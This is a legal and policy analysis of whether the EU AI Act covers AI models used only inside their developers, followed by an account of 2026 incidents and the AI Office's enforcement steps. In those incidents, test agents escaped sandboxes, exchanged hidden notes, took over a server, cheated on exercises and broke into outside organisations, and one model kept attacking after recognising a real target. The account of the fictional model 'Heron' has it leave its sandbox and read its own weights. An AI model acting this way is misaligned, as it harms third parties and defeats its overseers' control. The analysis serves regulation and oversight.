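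A court could hold that the Act does not cover models that only their developer uses, and still find that a company selling Heron should have assessed the model's risks during training. It could also decide that the Act covers use by staff but not the training before it.

Matteo Pistillo, a co-author of *AI Behind Closed Doors*, has analysed in detail whether the Act covers models that only their developers use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* summarised the first version of his analysis in December 2025, and he revised it in May 2026 as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. He sets out arguments on both sides and leans towards coverage, but still calls the question open. Legislators did not settle it when they amended the Act in July 2026. The updated text on the EU AI Act's *Article 2* page shows changes only to paragraphs that do not address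 it.

### From the system to the model inside it

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there. For general-purpose models, the same sentence lists only placing on the market. The difference matters because Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives a new agent to its engineers in Dublin has therefore put a system into service, even if no customer uses it. The system must also have an intended purpose, but Pistillo argues that internal use can be that purpose if the provider intended it.

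Covering only the system would achieve little, because most of the Act's duties for systems concern high-risk uses, and writing software isn't listed as one. The duties that matter most for a dangerous internal agent are in Article 55, and they apply to the model.

Pistillo gets from the system to the model as follows:

1. Companies mostly use general-purpose models internally, because these are their most capable ones.
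2. To do useful work, the model needs other components, such as tools, computing power and access to the company's code. Together they form an AI system.
3. The company supplies that system to its own staff in the EU, which is putting it into service.
4. Under Recital 97, a model that a provider builds into its own system and puts into service "should be considered to be placed on the market".
5. Article 2(1)(a) therefore covers the model, and the provider's duties apply.

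AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows why companies build such systems. It combines Gemini models with other software. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had improved the efficiency of the company's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. Gemini's weights could not have done this without the other software. Kwon and Casper, who include unclear scope among the three gaps they identify, accept the argument and expect it to cover most internal models in regular use.

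Pistillo's argument depends heavily on Recital 97. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital can help explain a rule, but a recital can't override the articles. Pistillo himself relies on this limit when he rejects a broad research exemption suggested by Recital 109. A laboratory could argue from the same limit that Recital 97 cannot extend "putting into service" to models, because the legislators used the phrase for systems and left it out for models in the same sentence.

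Pistillo suggests, while admitting that he is speculating, that they may have left it out because the recital made it unnecessary. A better answer is that Recital 97 explains words already in the articles. Under Article 3(10), a company makes a model available on the market by supplying it for distribution or for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. That wording is broad enough to include a model running inside a company's own commercial system, so the recital doesn't contradict it.

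Pistillo also considers a shorter route, in which internal business use counts as placing a model on the market whether or not the model is part of a system, but he is right to prefer the route through Recital 97. The Commission's guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a "business related context", and an EU regulation on goods linked to deforestation goes further and includes use in a trader's own business. But Pistillo doubts that the shorter route fits the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", and it would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. Article 3(11) refers to use "in the Union", whereas Article 3(10) refers to use "on the Union market", and a company's internal use is not obviously use on a market.

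Pistillo's remaining argument is that exempting general-purpose models and the systems built on them until release would be an odd result for a law concerned with systemic risk. The Act would still cover other internal systems, such as one built on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised model for predicting protein structures, but not an agent that helps to design its own successor. This argument supports his reading but doesn't establish it, because legislators sometimes write laws with odd results, and the Act would impose hardly any duties on the AlphaFold system either.

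### The exception for purely internal processes

Recital 97, as reproduced on euaiact.com, contains an exception that seems to describe internal use, but it excludes models with systemic risk, which "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". For other models, the duties do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.

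In late 2024, the Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models combined the two sentences into a test. A provider can use the exception only if the process is not essential to a product or service, nobody's rights are affected and the model does not carry systemic risk. The test excludes Heron, which was trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, but a small model that summarises a laboratory's meetings could qualify.

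The sentence makes sense only as a limit on the exception for internal processes. A laboratory might reply that no obligations are "relevant" to Heron, because under the same recital the obligations begin when a model goes on the market, and Heron isn't on the market. But on that reading the sentence would have no effect, because a model with systemic risk that is already on the market has those obligations anyway.

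The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 list use for internal processes, alongside APIs and downloads, as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo quotes only the words "used for internal processes", which makes the example sound broader than it is. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the example covers only processes that a product or service for outsiders depends on, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* has since repeated both conditions. The example does not mention systemic risk, so if a model with systemic risk is used internally in a way that meets neither condition, the case for coverage rests on the recital and the earlier FAQ.

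Many internal uses would meet one of the two conditions anyway. If the laboratory used Heron to rank applicants for jobs in Dublin, as our staffing agency does with its software, the ranking would affect their rights. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's plan for xAI's Grok to read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to decide what each user sees. The service would depend on this copy of Grok even though users would never talk to it.

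Writing product code is a less clear case, because engineers could do it without the model. How "essential" the model is may depend on how much the company relies on it. Kwon and Casper report that, by early 2026, Dario Amodei had put the AI-written share of Anthropic's internal code at about 90%. A company in that position could hardly maintain its products at the same pace without the model. Research on a future model fits the example less easily, because no current customer depends on it.

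### Research on models and research with models

The definition of a general-purpose model gives laboratories a stronger objection. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If Heron falls outside the definition, it cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the reservation in Recital 97 does not apply. The recital limits this exclusion to models that serve "the sole purpose" of such activities, but the article, which takes precedence, omits the word "sole".

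However, Article 3(63) can't settle the argument over coverage, because the exclusion ends once the provider places the model on the market, and the dispute is over what counts as doing so. If internal use in a system counts, the exclusion has ended by the time staff rely on Heron for their work. Otherwise, it lasts as long as the company keeps the model to itself, perhaps permanently.

Article 2(6), which does not depend on market placement in this way, exempts AI systems or models, including their output, "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of ...". On Pistillo's narrow reading, a model used both for research and for drafting marketing copy is not exempt, because it has more than one purpose. Under Recital 25, the Act still applies to other AI systems that people use for research.

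A model that a laboratory trained only to improve other AI models is a harder case. Its sole purpose is research, but the research may not be "scientific". The Act does not define "scientific" research or "product-oriented" research, which Recital 25 treats separately. To distinguish them, Pistillo looks at the scale and purpose of the work, two criteria he takes from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. In REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or improves how a company makes it, for example by scaling up production in a pilot plant.

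OpenAI's work on sparse networks would qualify as scientific by both. Its researchers trained small models, similar in design to the outdated GPT-2, and forced most of the weights to zero so that they could follow the models' computations. Other researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and then see whether auditors can find it. Making better use of graphics processors in the company's main training runs would be product-oriented, because it improves how the company makes its products.

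The comparison with chemicals works less well for scale. A limit of one tonne has no obvious counterpart in AI, and some plainly scientific projects are enormous, such as CERN's Large Hadron Collider. By contrast, the preamble to EU data protection law calls for a broad understanding of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Pistillo mentions this only in his notes, but a laboratory's lawyers would make it their first argument, since data protection law already applies to AI companies. If a court adopted that definition unchanged, though, almost nothing would be left in Recital 25's separate category of product-oriented research. When a company sells models, its research on how to build the next one looks like product development in the ordinary sense.

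Some projects will still fall between the two. A team might study a new way for networks to learn with no product in mind, and two years later the company might build its next model on the result.

Article 2(6) may also leave a gap for laboratories that plan carefully. It exempts systems "or" models, so a company could build an agent solely for research around a general-purpose model. Pistillo notes that the agent might then be exempt even though the model, which has many purposes, is not. In that case, no covered system would be in service, and the company could argue that Recital 97 does not cover the model either. The company would still have to show that the agent's research was scientific.

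### Testing by staff

Pistillo sees no conflict between covering internal use and Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. If putting a system into service includes giving it to staff, the exclusion ends when staff start using it. In December he counted pre-training and post-training among the excluded activities, but in the May revision he says the exclusion could cover all or only some of the stages before deployment.

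A company could answer that its staff are still testing the model. Anthropic has said that it gave employees snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 (versions saved during late training) for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and that more and more employees began using them. An engineer who fixes a real bug with a snapshot and reports how well it did is both using the model and evaluating it.

Calling this a test may not help the company, because the last sentence of Article 2(8) removes "testing in real world conditions" from the exclusion. An engineer who runs an unfinished agent on live company code to learn how it performs its intended job is arguably testing it in real-world conditions. The company would have a better claim to the exclusion if it kept the agent in a sandbox with copies of old code.

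But losing the exclusion does not by itself create any duties. The Act's detailed rules on real-world testing are for high-risk systems, which a coding agent usually is not, and Article 55 still applies only if the model is on the market. The sentence therefore removes a defence but does not substitute for Recital 97.

### A company with its staff and servers in the United States

Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers wherever they are located, but only if they place a model on the EU market or put a system into service in the EU. Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" is still unclear.

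Suppose engineers in San Francisco use Heron on servers in Texas, and nobody else has access. The laboratory has not supplied Heron for use in the EU, even if it sells other models there. Pistillo's argument would not bring Heron under the Act.

If engineers in the Dublin office log in to the same servers, the computing still happens in Texas but the use happens in Dublin. Pistillo would treat this as the company's own use in the Union. That is the sensible reading, since otherwise any foreign company could avoid the Act by keeping its servers abroad. Article 2(1)(b) separately covers deployers established or located in the EU, which could include the Dublin office. It is less clear how much use is enough for the Act to apply. An engineer from San Francisco who logs in to Heron from a conference in Paris is also using it in the EU, but a court would probably not apply Article 55 on the basis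 of one afternoon's work.

Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an automated researcher abroad and shares its results with European staff. On a broad reading, code that Heron writes in Texas for a chatbot with European users could also count as output used in the EU.

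However, Article 2(1)(c) covers only systems, and that coverage does not seem to extend to the model here. Recital 97 requires the system to be on the market or in service, and a system used only in Texas has not been put into service, because Article 3(11) requires use in the Union. The Act might therefore impose the few duties that apply to the agent but not the many that would apply to Heron.

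A US company's model could still fall under the Act through the guidelines' example of internal processes. If Heron in Texas decided which European customers' accounts to suspend, it would affect the rights of people in the Union even without any European employees. However, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines tie all their examples to the EU market, so a process that served only American customers would not count.

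### Whether duties reach back to training

If the laboratory later releases Heron, Article 2(8) appears to exempt everything it did before the release, yet several duties concern that period. The Commission's 2024 *General FAQ* lists notifying the Commission about training compute, documenting training and testing, and assessing risks from development as duties concerning the research and development phase of models that are intended for the market but not yet on it. The Commission promised to clarify how this fits with Article 2(8), but Orrick found no significant explanation in the guidelines that followed.

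Some lawyers think the exclusion is complete. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the duty to report serious incidents also depends on market placement, so an accident during an internal test of an unreleased model has no clear reporting channel to the AI Office. He wants the Commission to create one through the Code of Practice, guidance or a separate mechanism. The Act's definition of a provider supports both views, because it requires a company to have developed a model and placed it on the market.

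Article 52 is hard to reconcile with a complete exclusion of unreleased models, because its deadline for notifying the Commission can fall before training ends. If the Act had no effect before release, that deadline would never bind the developer of a new model. Unlike Recital 97, Article 52 is binding, so at least one duty must apply during development.

Article 55 is best read as imposing a duty that covers development but can be enforced only after release. When the laboratory releases Heron in September, it must be able to show that it assessed the risks stemming from the model's development. It can't do that convincingly unless someone watched the training run in spring, but the AI Office can't penalise a failure until after the release. This reading is consistent with both the word "development" in Article 55 and the exclusion in Article 2(8).

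This reading leaves a gap if the laboratory cancels the release. In the timetable, staff found in June that Heron had left its sandbox and read part of its weight file. If the laboratory then abandoned the model before anyone used it, the duties under Article 55 would never become enforceable, even though the incident might interest the AI Office more than anything in a successful project. Kwon and Casper think that the Code requires incident reports even for models that are never released. But they also accept that the Code covers only models within the Act's scope, so it is still uncertain whether the Code would apply to Heron.

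In October 2026, while the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents, a Commission official gave Euronews another interpretation. Bot Mutiny reports the official as saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Article 2(8) contains no such condition, so the Commission would have to show that an escape ends the testing that the article excludes, or that another provision covers the effects of the escape.

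The exclusion is weakest for a model that is already on the market. It covers work on a model "prior to" market entry, and Freshfields explains that the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development and use by the same provider. If the laboratory releases Heron in September and trains it further in November, the November version belongs to a model that has already entered the market, so the provider's duties continue. A new large pre-training run would start a new model, and the uncertainty about development would return. A small update can therefore fall under stricter rules than a far more capable successor.

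### Five cases

The table applies these provisions to an American laboratory that sells a chatbot in the EU and has an office in Dublin. All the models exceed the 10^25 threshold. "Covered" means that the duties for model providers apply under the Commission's published interpretation, which a court could still reject.

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory trains a new model that nobody uses yet | Disputed | Article 2(8) excludes development before market entry, but Articles 52 and 55 include duties that concern it |
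| Staff in San Francisco and Dublin use a snapshot to write code for the chatbot | Covered | The laboratory has put its own system into service in the EU, and the work supports a product on sale there |
| Staff in San Francisco use a model only for AI research, and the results stay in the United States | Not covered | Nobody supplies or uses the model in the EU |
| The Dublin office uses the same model for the same research | Disputed | The use is in the EU, but the laboratory can argue that it is scientific research, or development before market entry |
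| Staff use a new version of a model that is already on the EU market | Covered | The Commission treats both versions as one model, which has already entered the market |

The laboratory could contest the result for product code by calling the snapshot an unfinished prototype. That argument would be hard to defend if hundreds of engineers relied on the snapshot every day and customers were running the code it wrote. It would be stronger in the first week, when a few engineers were trying the snapshot out. The Act gives no date or number of users at which a trial becomes ordinary use.

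The same weights do the same work in both research cases, so a model that sabotaged its successor in San Francisco would do as much harm as one that did so in Dublin. Europeans would be exposed once the successor went on sale. The law would then apply to the successor, but the AI Office would have had no right to information about the model that helped to build it. A laboratory that wanted to avoid the dispute could block access from Dublin.

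This limit is normal, since EU law can't regulate everything that happens in California. But even if Pistillo's interpretation were fully accepted, the EU would still depend on where companies choose to do their most sensitive research. California's SB 53 expressly mentions internal use and would be more useful for the team in San Francisco.

Kwon and Casper agree with Pistillo on coverage, but they say that for purely internal systems the regulator would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, because the Code ties the detailed model report to market placement. If Recital 97 makes internal use in the EU count as market placement, that limit should no longer apply. Heron's report would then be due on 1 July, when staff in Dublin begin using the model for research, instead of 76 days later. The full evaluation would also have to come before 1 July, which is close to what METR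 asked laboratories to do in 2025.

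## Escapes from test environments and the first enforcement steps, 2026

Heron is invented, but in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. The European Commission has since questioned both companies and must now decide whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It left off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes without a direct internet connection. On 8 July they got round that restriction, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, looking for answers to the exercises.

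Most of the activity came from a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Only a few employees used this model, and OpenAI never intended to release it. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The copies in the test ran without the filters that customers' copies have.

The trouble had been building for two months. These dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

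| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplies software |
| Late May | Agents get unauthorised internet access, and an internal team sees some of it |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that someone has taken administrator control of the software server, and shut it down |
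| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders on its own systems, and announced the breach three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its agents. That alert came 11 days after the agents first gained internet access in July. The agents moved much faster, taking less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having high-level access to several groups of machines.

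OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders handling the July outage did not realise that agents had been exchanging notes, although another team had seen this in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports OpenAI's finding that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour, because agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings for weaknesses.

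The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and stored material in a stranger's account at a company OpenAI calls "Organization 1". OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents were trying to preserve themselves. The 898 exercises included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed in their notes during the incident were among those 198. Most agents had already got the expected answer by cheating, but they continued because they had read online that the grading software also checked how a solver found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging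 Face could not have improved their scores. In its written reasoning, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized".

Hugging Face published a detailed account before OpenAI did. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared Hugging Face's 23 pages with the short update OpenAI had issued by late July. OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

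### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six runs, a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Three Anthropic models were involved, each in a different incident, although press reports often mention only one.

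| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Over four runs, it took credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | It recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials taken from a security company to get into more of that company's systems | It considered that the attack might be real, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
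| An unnamed research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

These models reached the internet without forcing their way out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. Anthropic's instructions had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is fair for the third incident but fits the first less well, because Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had recognised a real company's system. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not designed as a comparison.

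The earliest incidents happened in April, but nobody noticed them until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything. It published its account on 30 July, while still trying to reach the third. The incidents later led to a temporary halt in training and to organisational changes, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

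Spot checks would probably have missed the incidents. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time, or checking every possible internet connection before the tests began, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### The three conditions applied to the incidents

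No customer was involved in either company's tests. Each company used its own models under its own authority, so if the Act's definition of a deployer applies to tests, each company was the deployer.

| Condition for oversight by the deployer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable deployer exists | Holds: OpenAI ran the tests | Holds, though Anthropic relied on Irregular for the environment |
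| The deployer can see and stop the system | Holds in principle: OpenAI had alerts and could stop the tests, but resumed them without understanding the earlier warnings | Holds in principle: Anthropic had transcripts and could stop the tests, but did not check them in time |
| The harm comes through the deployer's use | Holds: the agents were working on OpenAI's exercises | Holds: the models were working on exercises that Anthropic had set |

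Oversight failed even though all three conditions held, at least formally. These conditions allow a deployer to prevent harm, but someone still has to look at the evidence and be willing to interrupt the work. In both cases, the decisive prompt came from outside the company. Hugging Face helped OpenAI connect the two investigations, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start its own investigation.

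The victims could not have overseen the tests. Hugging Face could defend its servers but could not switch off OpenAI's agents, and two of the organisations Anthropic's models attacked did not know they had been in danger. Article 26 would not have helped them, because a hacking test is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the Act protects outsiders here, it must be through the duties of model providers.

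### The AI Office's powers from 2 August 2026

Providers had owed those duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its enforcement powers, which it exercises through the AI Office, began on 2 August, three days after Anthropic's disclosure. The Commission can now:

- request documents and information, and fine a provider that fails to answer or gives incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains;
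- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk;
- order a provider to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The percentage becomes the higher figure once a company's turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

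The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. For an evaluation, the Commission can request as much access as the provider's own employees have, including access to a model's weights and the computers that run it. It can also make the provider turn off logging that would reveal what the testers did. Otherwise, a provider could see the questions in a hacking test and train its next model to pass them.

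In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety. The regulation's example is an order that keeps a model off the market. Such an order would have added little in OpenAI's case, since the company never planned to sell the main model and had shut it down by the end of July. An order about security or training would be more useful for a model that its developer keeps in-house.

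The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

### From voluntary disclosure to possible proceedings

An official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. In August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to some model providers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the office left others out because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

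On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The panel has 60 independent experts, including Bengio, Stix and Samwald, according to the European Commission. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told them that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Virkkunen said the same day that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, though this was a political judgement that a court need not share.

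In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. Its requests also covered external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. She named no company, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office had sent both companies requests after finding their voluntary documents insufficient.

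Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The most recent account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026), quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

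Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. Before it could impose a fine, it would have to send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It could also close the case without a fine, and reopen it later if it learned that its decision had relied on misleading information. A fine before the end of 2026 is extremely unlikely.

### Whether Article 55 covers the tests

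Some lawyers, including Barry Scannell, think the exclusion for research and testing before market entry covers the break-ins, because both companies were testing models at the time. But according to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The argument for a breach would run roughly as follows:

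1. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use.
2. Cyberattacks and loss of control are two of the four risks that the Code requires its signatories to consider, and both companies have signed it.
3. A company that tests a model's hacking skills with safeguards removed can foresee that the model might attack a real target.
4. An assessment that overlooked an open internet connection, or ignored signs that agents were getting past the barriers, was therefore inadequate.

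The break-ins alone are not enough evidence for the last step, since a careful company can also be unlucky. OpenAI's missed warnings are better evidence, because its staff had seen unauthorised internet access weeks before the tests resumed. Anthropic had no comparable warning that is publicly known, but it failed to verify the connection or watch the runs.

Both companies can also point out that the law calls for such tests. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and under the Code testers should have access, where appropriate, to a model version with few safeguards. In July the European Commission emphasised that providers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. But if the Act makes a dangerous test necessary, the duty to mitigate risk is naturally read as covering the safety of that test, because otherwise a provider could fulfil its duty to test a model for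 hacking by letting it hack a third party.

### Released and unreleased models

How strong this argument is depends most on which model did what. The exclusion gives OpenAI little protection for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in the EU. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied part of a private dataset into a public one. They caused only a small share of the harm, but that may be enough to bring part of the incident under the Act.

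The law is harder to apply to OpenAI's research model. OpenAI (2026) called the model "pre-release" in its first statement, on 21 July, but clarified a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release. The difference matters because the duty to assess risks from development may never become enforceable for a model that its developer never sells. OpenAI's employees did use the model for research, so the dispute over internal deployment also applies, including the question of whether anyone used it in the EU.

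The Commission could also regard the prototype as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is already on the market, if both models came from the same large pre-training run. OpenAI describes them as comparable in scale, but that doesn't show whether they share a run.

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are named models, unlike the research model. If Anthropic ran the tests after putting them on the EU market, the exclusion should not apply to them. If it ran the tests before release, it has the same defence as OpenAI has for its prototype. Anthropic's account of the incidents places the earliest in April but does not date each run.

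### Harm outside the laboratory

Article 2(8) makes no exception for tests that harm outsiders. Its exception for testing in real-world conditions fits these incidents badly, because neither company meant to test its models on real organisations.

Outside harm could still matter for the duty to report serious incidents, if the Act covers the models. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July and told the Commission before going public the next day, so it met the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, which put the five-day deadline at 29 July, and went public on 30 July. The Commission has confirmed that Anthropic told it before going public but has not published the date. Some of the harm may instead fall under the Code's 15-day limit, which Anthropic met.

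OpenAI may have had an earlier deadline. By 5 July its staff knew that someone had taken administrator control of an internal server, and had already linked suspicious activity there to the ExploitGym test. If that was a serious breach, OpenAI had to report it to the AI Office by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it told the server software's maker about the flaw on 6 July, but its report does not mention telling the AI Office at that stage. Telling the AI Office would not necessarily have prevented the attack, since the office had no enforcement powers yet, but it would have given someone outside the company a reason to ask why the tests were resuming.

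### Whether an EU organisation was among the victims

The Commission asked both companies whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc. An EU victim would make it easier to show an effect on the Union, which the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. But a test that the Act excludes would remain excluded even if there were an EU victim. An EU victim is also not essential if the provider already sells the model in the EU, because the provider's duties then apply wherever the victim is.

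Tech Policy Press describes Hugging Face as an American platform, but European developers also depend on it, so an attack there could affect the EU even if no European company's own computers were breached. Such effects seem a better measure of systemic risk than the victim's registered address. A break-in at one small firm in Lyon could affect the EU market less than damage to a platform that thousands of European developers use.

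### Fines for events before August

All the break-ins that the two companies disclosed in July happened before the Commission could impose fines. The duties in Article 55 already applied, but the companies could argue that a penalty introduced later cannot cover earlier conduct. This is a serious objection because EU law generally protects people and companies from retroactive punishment.

The Commission's case would be safer if it could show that a failure continued after 2 August, for example if a company had still not corrected its risk assessment. OpenAI's agent in training reached the internet again on 20 September. That incident avoids the timing problem, but it did little harm and raises the same question about development before release. A case over an incomplete or misleading answer to a request from the AI Office would be simpler still, because the Commission could fine the company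 for the answer without first proving that the underlying test broke the law.

### Facts that are not public

Neither the Commission nor the companies have published the requests or the replies, and outsiders do not know what was missing from the voluntary documents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not named the three organisations. OpenAI has not named Organization 1 either. This may be justified, since naming a victim could attract other attackers, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether any of these organisations is based in the EU.

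Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations, though it promised to release one with light redactions. It was also discussing an independent review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts and could test the relevant models. Such a review could show how often the models recognised a real target and continued, but METR would also need Anthropic's risk assessments to judge whether the company should have foreseen the danger.

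Those assessments are probably the most important missing evidence. For a released model covered by the Code, the AI Office should already have a report explaining why the provider considered the risks acceptable. Officials could compare OpenAI's report with what its staff had seen in May and June. There may be no such report for the research prototype.
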